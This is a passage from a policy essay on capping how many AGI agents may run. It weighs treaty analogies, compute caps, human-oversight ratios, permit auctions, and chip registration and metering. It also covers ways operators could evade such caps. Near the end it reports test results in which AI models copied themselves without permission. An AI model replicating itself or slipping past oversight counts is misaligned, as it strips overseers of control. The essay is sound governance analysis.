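A thief who stole a gram of sarin would still need precursor chemicals, equipment and skilled staff to make a tonne, and acquiring any of these would give investigators a chance to notice. With the stolen weights of an AGI, the thief would need only chips to start one agent or a hundred thousand from the same file. A single leak of weights can also supply unlicensed operators permanently.

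Copying also makes it harder to reverse an increase in the number of agents. Inspectors watched states destroy their declared chemical weapons, and nobody can use those weapons again. But if an operator deletes a model's weights in front of an inspector, another copy may exist in a vault, on a rented server or in another country. The regulator can verify that agents have stopped running on a particular machine, but it can hardly rule out that someone will restart them.

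A cap on AGI agents could also be broken much faster than a limit on warheads. After New START expired, either side could begin loading extra warheads onto its missiles, but that takes crews and months of work that satellites may detect. If a data centre had room for ten million agents but permits for only one million, its operator could start running ten times the permitted number within minutes, use them for a day's work and return to the limit before anyone read the logs. A treaty that relied on 18 inspections a year, or on declarations due 90 days after the year ends, would be far too slow to catch this.

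The chemical treaty's limit on reaction vessels offers a partial answer. A state with 500 litres of vessels can't suddenly make 100 tonnes of nerve agent. If a regulator limited the chips available for running agents, as well as the number of agents running, an operator would have to acquire more chips before it could exceed the cap by much, and chips, like nerve agents but unlike model weights, have to be manufactured.

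In this respect AGI agents fall between chemicals and bacteria. The weights are like a seed culture, which is tiny, easy to hide and able to multiply without limit, and the data centre is like the tank the culture needs to grow in. Breweries, drug companies and universities all use fermentation tanks, so a worldwide limit on tanks was never realistic. Data centres large enough for a million agents are fewer and more expensive, and their electricity use is very easy to notice, so a cap on AGI agents has a better chance than a numerical limit on bacteria would have had.

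That advantage may shrink, because a 100-litre vessel holds the same amount every year, while a fixed limit on chips would allow more agents as chips get faster.

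## How would the limit be set and shared out?

Since faster chips can run more agents, the designers of a cap have to decide whether to fix the number of agents, its yearly growth, the number of companies with large fleets, or the amount of computing power. These choices would lead to very different populations within a few years, even if each started with a million agents.

### Four forms of limit

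The simplest limit is a fixed cap. The regulator might issue a million permits, after which a new agent can start only when another one stops. Everyone knows the limit in advance, but somebody has to choose it before anyone has seen what a million agents do.

A limit on yearly growth avoids choosing a final number. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, uses such a limit. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, countries in the scenario let their production of robots and AI chips grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a ceiling of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, describe a limit of one doubling a year. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the two rates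 lead to very different totals. After five years, one million agents would become 32 million if they doubled every year and about a billion if they quadrupled.

A growth limit gives people time to notice problems at two million agents before there are four million. It is useful if the main concern is sudden disruption, because businesses and governments can adapt as the number rises. If the danger begins at a particular number of agents, though, a growth limit only postpones it.

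A third form is a fleet licence, which a company would need before running more than, say, 10,000 agents. The regulator could first check how the company monitors its agents. But if fifty companies qualified and each ran as many agents as it could afford, there would be no overall limit. Companies might also split their fleets into groups of 9,999 to avoid needing a licence. Licences therefore work better as a condition for holding permits than as a replacement for them.

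The remaining form is a ceiling on compute, for which there is a detailed proposal with actual numbers.

### Aguirre's compute caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two hard caps, meant to prevent AI from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. The chapter *How to not build AGI* sets them at:

- 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation behind any output of an AI model, including its training
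- 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the rate of computation while the model runs

Both are starting values that governments could adjust. Aguirre accepts that computation is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but it is useful as a backstop because inspectors can measure and verify it. Checking the caps would require the cooperation of only a handful of firms, because so few companies make advanced chips.

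If an agent needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as in the earlier example, a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough for 100,000 agents. The worldwide number could be higher. The appendix *Compute accounting technical details* defines the rate for a single series of outputs, as the computation that goes into the next output divided by the time since the last one. Under this definition, systems that exchange nothing have separate totals. The appendix also allows an approximation based on the speed of the whole cluster of chips, under which 100,000 unconnected agents in one cluster would reach the cap. With either method, a company could build ten such clusters and run a million agents.

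The rate cap restricts how many agents can work together, because the appendix counts every computation that could have changed an output, including work by other AI models. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 200,000 agents contributing to one continuous project would have a combined rate of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, twice the limit. The cap tracks the danger of collective capability more closely than a headcount would, but it is far too high to have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. At the same rate per agent, the 1,200 agents on the message board would have used about 1% of the allowance.

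The cap on total computation would hardly affect a single agent. Suppose training used half of the 10²⁷ FLOP. An agent running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 16,000 years to use the rest, while a connected group running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 58 days. Under the appendix's definition, the total excludes AI work done before a person made a significant change to the input. Taken literally, the cap would therefore require a person to step in about every two months for a group running at full speed. That is an interesting safeguard, but it doesn't limit the number of agents.

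Aguirre cites a study to show how quickly better software could loosen the caps. In the study, the computation needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would run about 1.6 million of today's agents after three years, instead of 100,000.

Other proposals limit what developers may build. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft ban on developing AI systems with more than a certain amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current AI. If current models are already good enough to run as AGI agents, a freeze on capability alone would leave companies free to run as many as they liked.

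*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would instead limit the electricity that companies use to run models for customers, and leave training alone. The proposal is meant to save energy and help smaller companies, but a limit on inference also affects running agents more directly than a limit on training does. More efficient chips would loosen the limit by letting companies run more agents on the same electricity.

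A compute ceiling also has to deal with ordinary consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the AI Futures Project would respond if production of these chips were on course to roughly double from its current level. Governments could then extend cap-and-trade to them or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI. The redesign might not stop people from running agents someone else has trained.

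### How many agents people can oversee

Whatever form the limit takes, someone has to choose a number, and one reasonable basis is how many agents people can properly supervise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to this idea, though it advises individual organisations. It recommends setting a maximum sustainable workload for each human reviewer at each level of risk. If the work exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

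Extended to a whole population, the rule gives a cap of

N = H × r

where H is the number of trained overseers and r is the number of agents each can supervise. As an illustration, 20,000 overseers with 50 agents each would support one million permits. Nobody has established either figure, and the result is very sensitive to both:

| Overseers | 5 agents each | 50 agents each | 100 agents each |
|---|---|---|---|
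| 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 40,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

The number of overseers is easier to check, but it overstates how many are on duty at any one time. Agents can run all 168 hours of the week, while an overseer works about 40. If 20,000 overseers were employed, fewer than 5,000 would be on duty at a time on average, enough for about 240,000 agents. Keeping 20,000 on duty day and night would take 84,000 people.

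The figure of 50 agents per overseer is much less reliable. Anthropic's monitor analysed about one decision every 80 seconds for each running agent, or 45 an hour, so 50 agents would make 2,250 an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge a decision, they can review 120 an hour, about 5% of the total. If overseers had to review every decision, each could handle fewer than three agents, and the cap would fall from one million to about 53,000.

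Fifty agents per person is therefore realistic only if software can safely handle the other 95% of decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends roughly this arrangement, with automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, unusual or high-stakes ones. The software must then recognise which actions need human review.

Recent research gives reasons to start well below 50. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of agents' actions strain legal accountability even when one person oversees one agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that people often can't keep up with monitoring agents in real time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that someone who approves every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. It adds that the right threshold is still unknown, especially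 for people who supervise many agents at once.

A regulator could measure the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known errors into the work that reviewers see and recording how many they catch. The regulator could give test groups 5, 10, 20 or 50 agents each, and set r at the largest number for which overseers caught, for example, 95% of the errors. It would have to repeat the test as agents got faster or better at hiding mistakes. It would also have to certify the overseers itself, because if companies could earn permits by hiring anyone they called an overseer, the cap would follow demand, as the American opioid quotas did.

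An oversight-based cap has a cost even if the regulator measures everything correctly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that human oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. A cap also prevents some useful work. Suppose companies would run three million agents without a cap. The millionth agent is worth $20,000 a year after its running costs, and the value of each further agent falls steadily to zero at the three-millionth. A cap of one million would sacrifice the work of two million agents worth $10,000 each on average, or $20 billion a year. If two million agents would have been just as safe, $15 billion of that loss was unnecessary.

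Some losses, such as a treatment that arrives five years late, are harder to value in money. Aguirre concedes that curing diseases without AGI would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He replies that human scientists with powerful AI tools could still make great progress, and that new medicines are of little use if AI destabilises society first. He adds that people can build AGI later if they find a safe way, whereas a disaster might be permanent. This is a good argument for waiting when the danger is irreversible, but a weaker one when the danger is lower wages, because governments can compensate workers but not patients who die waiting.

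### A cap or a tax

Instead of limiting the number of agents directly, a government could tax them. In the example, a tax of $20,000 a year on each agent would also lead companies to run one million, because any agent beyond that number would earn less than the tax. A government that knew exactly what agents were worth would get the same result from either method.

No government knows this exactly. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out in 1974 which method does better under uncertainty. His model treats the thing being regulated as a good, like clean air rather than pollution. Here the good is restraint, so q is the number of agents that companies refrain from running. C(q) is the cost of that restraint in lost work, and B(q) is its benefit in harm avoided. The marginal cost C′ and marginal benefit B′ are the cost and benefit of giving up one more agent. The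 best target is the point where the two are expected to be equal. Near that point, the advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

- Δ is the expected gain from using a tax instead of a cap, in dollars. If it is negative, the cap is better.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost.
- C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises as companies give up more agents. It is positive, because they give up the least valuable ones first.
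- B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes as they give up more. It is negative if each further agent given up prevents less harm than the one before.

The cap is the better choice when B″ is larger in absolute value than C″, meaning the harm from an extra agent changes faster than its value as the number of agents grows.

In the example, the value of an extra agent falls by $20,000 over two million agents, so C″ is 0.01. Suppose every agent is worth either $5,000 more or $5,000 less than the regulator thinks, with equal probability. That makes σ² 25 million. Companies run one million agents either way under a cap, but under the $20,000 tax they run 1.5 million if agents are worth more than expected and 500,000 if they are worth less.

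Now suppose that harm rises steeply past a threshold. Each agent beyond it causes $200,000 of damage a year, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 500,000 to 5.5 million agents. At one million there is a 10% chance of having passed it, so one more agent causes an expected $20,000 of harm, exactly what it is worth. Another 100,000 agents would raise the chance by two percentage points and the expected harm per agent by $4,000, so B″ is −0.04. The formula gives

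Δ = 25,000,000 × (−0.04 + 0.01) / (2 × 0.01²) = −$3.75 billion

The cap is better than the tax by $3.75 billion a year. The tax gains $1.25 billion on average by letting companies run more agents when agents are worth more, but the extra expected harm costs $5 billion.

An unknown threshold doesn't always favour a cap, however. Suppose that crossing it causes a single disaster costing $100 billion, no matter how far past it the population goes. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range of five million agents, expected harm rises steadily across that range, by the same $20,000 for each extra agent. B″ is then zero, and the tax is better by $1.25 billion.

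The cap regains its advantage if researchers can narrow the range. If they knew the disaster would begin somewhere between 1 million and 1.2 million agents, every agent in that range would add $500,000 of expected harm, and a tax that let the number reach 1.5 million would guarantee the disaster. Weitzman finds the case for a fixed quantity strongest when the benefits of restraint bend sharply, as they do here.

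A better argument for a cap on AGI agents comes from one of Weitzman's footnotes. The formula assumes that errors about costs and benefits are unrelated, but the case for a fixed quantity is stronger if restraint tends to be most valuable when it is most expensive. This is probably true of AGI agents, because unexpectedly capable agents would be worth more to companies and could also do more damage. A tax would let companies run more agents just when the agents are most dangerous.

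Copying also makes a tax harder to set. If agents are nearly identical and there is plenty of work for them, the hundred-thousandth extra agent may be worth almost as much as the first. C″ is then close to zero, and a small mistake in the tax can cause a huge change in the number of agents. Weitzman finds that taxes have an advantage when many producers have independent costs, because a tax leaves production to whoever can do it most cheaply. But the costs of a few AI companies with similar models and chips wouldn't be very independent, and the companies could get most of the same benefit by trading permits.

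*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) later found that the same rule holds for each of several governments acting strategically, if their uncertainties are independent. Those uncertainties may not be independent for AGI agents, since a new model can surprise every country in the same week. The original formula is also only an approximation near the target, and it measures everything in money, so it can't be used to decide how to treat a risk of human extinction.

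A tax is still an attractive way to address lost wages, but the government has to choose what to tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, instead of computation. If better software halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, the tax owed on that computation also halves, even though the AI displaces as much human work as before. A government could use revenue from a token tax to support workers and still keep a cap to prevent harms that money can't repair.

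### Dividing a million permits

Once the regulator has chosen a cap, it has to decide who gets the permits. Suppose four developers, A to D, compete for them. The regulator keeps 100,000 of the 1 million permits for a public reserve, which it can give to hospitals, universities and new companies, and divides the other 900,000 among the developers in one of three ways. All the figures are invented for illustration.

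| Recipient | By past use | By auction | By population served |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the largest developer | 450,000 | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| B, an established rival | 270,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| C, popular in large, poorer countries | 135,000 | 90,000 | 540,000 |
| D, a fast-growing newcomer | 45,000 | 270,000 | 90,000 |
| Public reserve | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Grandfathering shares out permits by past use, so each company may run a fraction of the agents it ran before. Bornstein and Bedi write this as A = γH, where A is the allowance, H is past use and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the four developers ran 1.5 million agents the year before and γ is 0.6, so developer A, which ran 750,000 of them, gets 450,000 permits. If companies knew the rule in advance, they could start useless agents to raise their totals, so the regulator would have to base H on a year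 that ended before it announced the plan.

Bornstein and Bedi prefer another free method, benchmarking, which sets a company's allowance by multiplying its current output by an efficiency standard and an adjustment factor. They worry that companies forced to buy allowances would move abroad. But a company that doubles its output also doubles its allowance. Unless the regulator shrinks everyone's share to fit a fixed total, benchmarking rewards efficiency without capping the number of agents.

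If companies can trade permits, the initial division mainly determines who gets paid. In the model that Bornstein and Bedi use, each company weighs the better performance it gets from more computation against the cost. Its best level of use falls from

(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

where a is the cost of a unit of computation, b is the market price of permission to use it, and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computation. If k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, use falls by half. The number of free permits a company receives doesn't appear in either expression, because a permit it uses is one it could have sold.

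At a permit price of $20,000 a year, trading would therefore bring all four developers to roughly the numbers in the auction column. Under division by past use, A would sell 90,000 permits for $1.8 billion, and D would buy 225,000 for $4.5 billion. Under division by population, C would sell 450,000 permits for $9 billion. An auction would raise $18 billion for the public, including $7.2 billion from A and $5.4 billion from D. The auction would cost every developer more than either free method, so all four would probably lobby against it.

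An important weakness of the model is that it takes the permit price as given. If a regulator issues too many permits, the price falls to almost nothing and the permits have almost no effect on use. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, notes that this happened early in the European Union's carbon market, before regulators tightened the cap. He proposes tradable permits for the computation used in high-stakes training, and would use the auction revenue to help poorer countries pay for audits and AI infrastructure.

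Christoph would also require fewer permits from developers with better safeguards. Applying this to agents would reward safety but allow more agents than permits. If every company earned a 20% discount, one million permits would cover 1.25 million agents. To keep the total number of agents fixed, the regulator would have to reduce the number of permits as safety scores improved.

Whether an auction or an equal division is fairer depends partly on who is bidding. Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, finds that prices work better than rationing when people's needs differ widely and their incomes are similar, and worse when needs are similar or incomes very unequal. Big AI companies can all raise money, and their uses for agents differ, which favours an auction among them. Countries differ enormously in wealth, so the case is stronger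 for dividing permits among them by population and letting each auction its share. National population is also harder to inflate than "population served", which C could increase by handing out free accounts.

Rich countries may not accept that. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that dividing robot permits will be the hardest part of a deal between the United States and China. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers. In the scenario, each permit costs around $200,000, so 80 million would be worth $16 trillion, or $47,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. That is close to the scenario's $45,000 citizens' dividend for 2032.

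### Permits and incumbents

A serious objection to any permit system is that it protects companies that are already large. In the division by past use, A receives ten times as many permits as D, although D could use 270,000. Trading helps only if incumbents are willing to sell. A might keep 90,000 idle permits and give up $1.8 billion a year if that prevented D from taking its customers. Idle permits concentrate power among the agents' owners, though they don't make the agent population more dangerous.

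Bornstein and Bedi think trading would help small companies, because efficient ones could sell their surplus allowances to larger rivals. The income may help a start-up survive, but a company that sells its allowances can't use them to grow. Three additional rules would do more to protect competition.

Permits could expire after a year, so that no company owned a permanent share of the cap. An auction would give newcomers another chance every year, whereas free renewal based on past use would return the same permits to the same companies. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused permits, but expiry would prevent this. If company A saved 100,000 permits and used them on top of the next year's million, 1.1 million agents could run at once. Saving makes sense for carbon dioxide permits because the gas does much the same damage whether it enters the air this year or next.

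The regulator could also set aside part of the public reserve for entrants. If half of it went to new companies in blocks of 5,000, ten could start without buying from an incumbent. The regulator would have to check who owned each company, or A could create ten subsidiaries and take all ten blocks. A company that outgrew its block would still have to buy more on the market or at the next auction, so the reserve would help companies enter more than grow.

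A holding limit is the most direct protection. Suppose no owner could control more than 30% of all permits, or 300,000. Developer A would have to give up 150,000 permits under division by past use and 60,000 under the auction, while C would have to give up 240,000 under division by population. The limit would have to count rented permits and those held by subsidiaries. Bornstein and Bedi make a similar proposal, smaller allowances for companies that engage in "monopolistic actions". A fixed percentage is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove misconduct.

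A holding limit wastes some value if A could use the permits better than its rivals. In the auction example, the 60,000 permits that A gave up would go to buyers who valued them at slightly less than $20,000 each. Even if those buyers valued them at only $15,000, and A's own uses were worth little more than the auction price, the loss would be at most about $300 million a year. That loss is small compared with the benefit of keeping one company from running more than a third of the world's AGI agents.

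## How could anyone check how many agents are running?

A limit of 300,000 permits per owner achieves little unless somebody can tell when an owner is running 400,000 agents. Agents can't be seen from outside a data centre, and identifiers for each instance cover only the agents that operators choose to register. Chips are easier to check because they are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. A regulator could therefore register and locate chips, meter their use, estimate how many agents that use could support, and compare the estimate with the number of permits it had issued.

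Scher and colleagues work out the early steps in detail in their draft agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored facilities, where the owners could keep running existing models. But their plan focuses on training, and they warn that controls on inference, which would include a cap on running agents, would need "more invasive measures".

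### Registering the chips

New chips would be relatively easy to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in the supply chain. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC produces nearly all of those chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors at a few plants could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the same plants.

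Chips already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues would require a declaration from anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Authorities would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip makers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. A company that bought 50,000 chips and declared 40,000 would have to explain the difference. The records are commercially sensitive, so foreign inspectors might see only samples.

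The register also has to track chips until they are decommissioned. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear era and want states to track shipments, keep inventories and verify that obsolete chips have been decommissioned. Without that last check, an owner could report 10,000 old chips as scrap and keep running agents on them. But their main concern is keeping chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and knowing where a chip is doesn't limit how many agents its lawful owner runs.

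No worldwide register exists in 2026, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers one feasible in the near term. The nearest thing is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule, issued by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026), is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in another country. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company based in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work between them.

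That threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the 1.4 agents per H200 in NVIDIA's benchmark, 750 H200s could run roughly 1,050 agents. The American rule is a useful model for a cap because it counts the computing power a customer can use, whoever owns the chips.

The drawback is that data centres have to reveal who their customers are and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that refusing is risky, because the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use.

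### Finding them

A registered chip can still end up in another country. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

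In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act, which had not yet become law, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The general method is simple. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the greatest possible distance is

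d = 200 × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds and d is in kilometres. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. An owner can slow the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up to make it seem closer.

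The owner could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret digital key and putting it in a device near the server. To make this harder, the chip has to prove cryptographically that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. NVIDIA has a service that provides this proof, called attestation, for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older generation that includes the H100.

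Fleet Intelligence also covers few chips. Martin reports just over 100,000, about half a percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that the customer installs the software and that NVIDIA can't use it to switch off a smuggled chip. Scher and colleagues expect software tracking to work against individuals and small groups but not against a determined government.

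*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes delay measurements as "not invasive", because they reveal little to the regulator about what a data centre does, but also as novel. Physical inspections are well established but invasive, and they need to be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that a March draft of the act allowed "periodic" audits, which might give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrived.

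### Metering their use

A chip in the right building may be idle, running dozens of agents or training a new model. Fleet Intelligence gives a slight indication of which, because it records each chip's power use, activity and memory traffic in near real time. It collects no customer documents, so it intrudes little on privacy. But the readings go to NVIDIA, which profits from selling more chips, so a regulator would want to receive them directly.

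Those readings don't show how many agents are running. A chip can be busy all day at a fraction of its arithmetic speed, because running a model often involves waiting for data from memory. The readings also don't reliably distinguish agents from other inference, such as translating a million documents.

A more ambitious proposal puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. This "guarantee processor" would monitor every instruction and all data going in and out, and count the operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no working prototypes exist. It suggests that where companies cooperate, regulators use the counters already in chips, and that they keep the sealed design for international agreements. Both sides of such an agreement would have to trust a device with access to everything the chip processes.

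*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, without opening the chips. Agents that browse websites or send email have to use that link, but a thousand agents working only with one another could produce very little outside traffic. The method also doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

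For now, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten recommend includes another check, which is to rerun work the operator has declared and see whether the results match. A regulator could adapt this to agents by choosing a random minute, asking the operator for a list of everything that was running then, and rerunning a sample of the jobs.

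Inspecting a random sample of jobs would be less intrusive than inspecting all of them. If an operator had labelled 10% of its jobs falsely, an inspector who examined 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false label, provided the inspector could recognise every false label. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%, and the inspector would need to examine about 300 jobs to raise it to 95%. Each job might contain a customer's medical records or unpublished code, so detecting rarer false labels would mean reading more private material.

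### From chips to agents

To estimate the number of agents at a site, the regulator can split C in the earlier formula, N = C / c, into parts that it can check:

N ≈ K × p × u × s / c

K is the number of chips, p is the speed of each in FLOP/s, u is the fraction of that speed in use, s is the share of the work that agents do, and c is still the compute one agent needs. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s. The meters show that 60% of their total speed is in use, and the operator declares that agents account for two thirds of that use. If each agent needs one H100's worth of compute, about 40,000 agents are running. If agents actually account for all of the use, the number is 60,000.

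Errors in each measurement add to the error in the agent count. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator knows the chips' total speed to within 2%, their use to within 5%, the agents' share to within 20% and the compute per agent to within 30%. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 36%. If the estimate is right at a cap of one million agents, the true number could easily be 360,000 higher or lower.

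If each permit covers a fixed amount of compute, the regulator can check whether an operator has complied without using c, the largest source of error. The combined error then falls to about 21%, or to about 7% if random sampling reduces the error in the agents' share to 5%. With a million permits, a 7% error is 70,000 permits' worth of compute. The regulator would still need c to know how many agents each permit allowed.

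### Why the permits have to shrink

Suppose one million agents use all of a fixed stock of hardware, and better software cuts the compute each one needs by the same factor every year:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| Sixfold | 1 million | 6 million | 36 million |

No chip has entered or left any of the buildings, so the register would show no change at all.

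Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate for the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that this compute halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly gain of about 2.8 times, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so the sixfold case lies slightly outside that range. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

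These figures describe training, and the compute needed to run an agent may fall at a different rate. Under a common rule of thumb, developers increase a model's size and its training data together, so training compute grows with the square of the size. If training takes a third of the compute, the model is then about 1.7 times smaller and takes about 1.7 times less compute to run. Epoch AI's inference figures give a similar factor of about 1.8, because capacity rose 4.6-fold while raw compute rose 2.6-fold. At 1.7 a year, one million agents would become three million after two years, compared with nine million at a threefold yearly rate. Nobody has measured the rate for AGI agents, and it could be much faster if developers get small models to do the same work.

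New hardware causes a similar drift even if the regulator counts FLOP/s. The GB300 beats the H200 by a factor of forty in NVIDIA's benchmark, though its advertised arithmetic speed is less than ten times as high. The rest of the gain came from memory, faster connections and software. The regulator would do better to rate each type of chip by how many standard agents it can run.

The regulator could do this with a fixed set of recorded jobs, like the coding sessions in that benchmark. Every year, testers would find the least compute needed to complete the jobs at the same quality and speed. The regulator would then divide the compute in each permit by the measured gain, so that one million permits would again allow roughly one million agents. After a threefold gain, a permit for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cover 3.3 × 10¹⁴, and after a second threefold gain it would cover 1.1 × 10¹⁴.

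Mistakes about the yearly gain also compound. If the regulator assumed a threefold gain each year and the real gain was sixfold, four million agents would be running after two years. The opposite mistake would leave only 250,000. Even with a perfect yearly adjustment, the number would climb towards three million just before each update at the threefold rate. Quarterly updates would hold the peak to about 1.3 million at that rate and 1.6 million at the sixfold rate.

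Operators would dislike every update. After two threefold efficiency gains, they could use only a ninth of their original compute for agents and would have to find other work for the rest. They would have a strong reason to hide their best improvements, and testers would need access to some of their most valuable trade secrets to get an accurate figure.

### Agents outside the register

Re-basing has no effect on people who never had permits. Suppose someone secretly keeps 100,000 H100s, each running one agent. If the number of agents each chip can run triples every year, those chips will run 900,000 agents after two years, while the legal population stays at one million. A hidden stock of chips that seemed tolerable at first could nearly double the total number of agents.

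The hidden stock of chips may be large. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI located the data centres holding just 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, some have small known owners and others have no identified owner. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers should be able to find more.

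Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents), mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Larger sites also need power lines and substations that are hard to disguise. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters too, since they use comparable amounts of electricity and someone could have converted one into a data centre.

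An operator could keep each site below 10 megawatts by dividing a million H100s among more than 100 sites. But every site needs technicians, suppliers and electricity, and any of the people involved might talk. If each of 100 sites had an independent 3% chance of being discovered in a year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was discovered. A single small site would probably stay hidden that year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations need less compute, finding hidden capacity is the first part of the system to fail.

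Openly released weights are a different problem, because nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025, and the model fits on one 80-gigabyte AI chip. A smaller version runs on a good laptop. Few people would call either model an AGI, but a later model that is one could be released the same way.

Hardware requirements keep falling as well. A good gaming card can perform very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of what one agent needs in the running example. If the computing power an agent needs fell to a third each year, the card could run one in about two years, provided it had enough memory. If it fell to a sixth each year, that would take about 15 months. If 100 million people owned such cards and one in a hundred ran an agent, a million agents would be missing from the register.

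Those agents would be less dangerous than the same number in one data centre, because they would have slow connections and a million different owners. But checking them would mean monitoring people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They would instead restrict research into more efficient AI. That might slow the problem, but it would add a second, very intrusive system of control.

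Agents might also start copies of themselves without permission. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute ran the tests in simplified, controlled settings and thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Newer models are more capable, so the results may understate the current risk.

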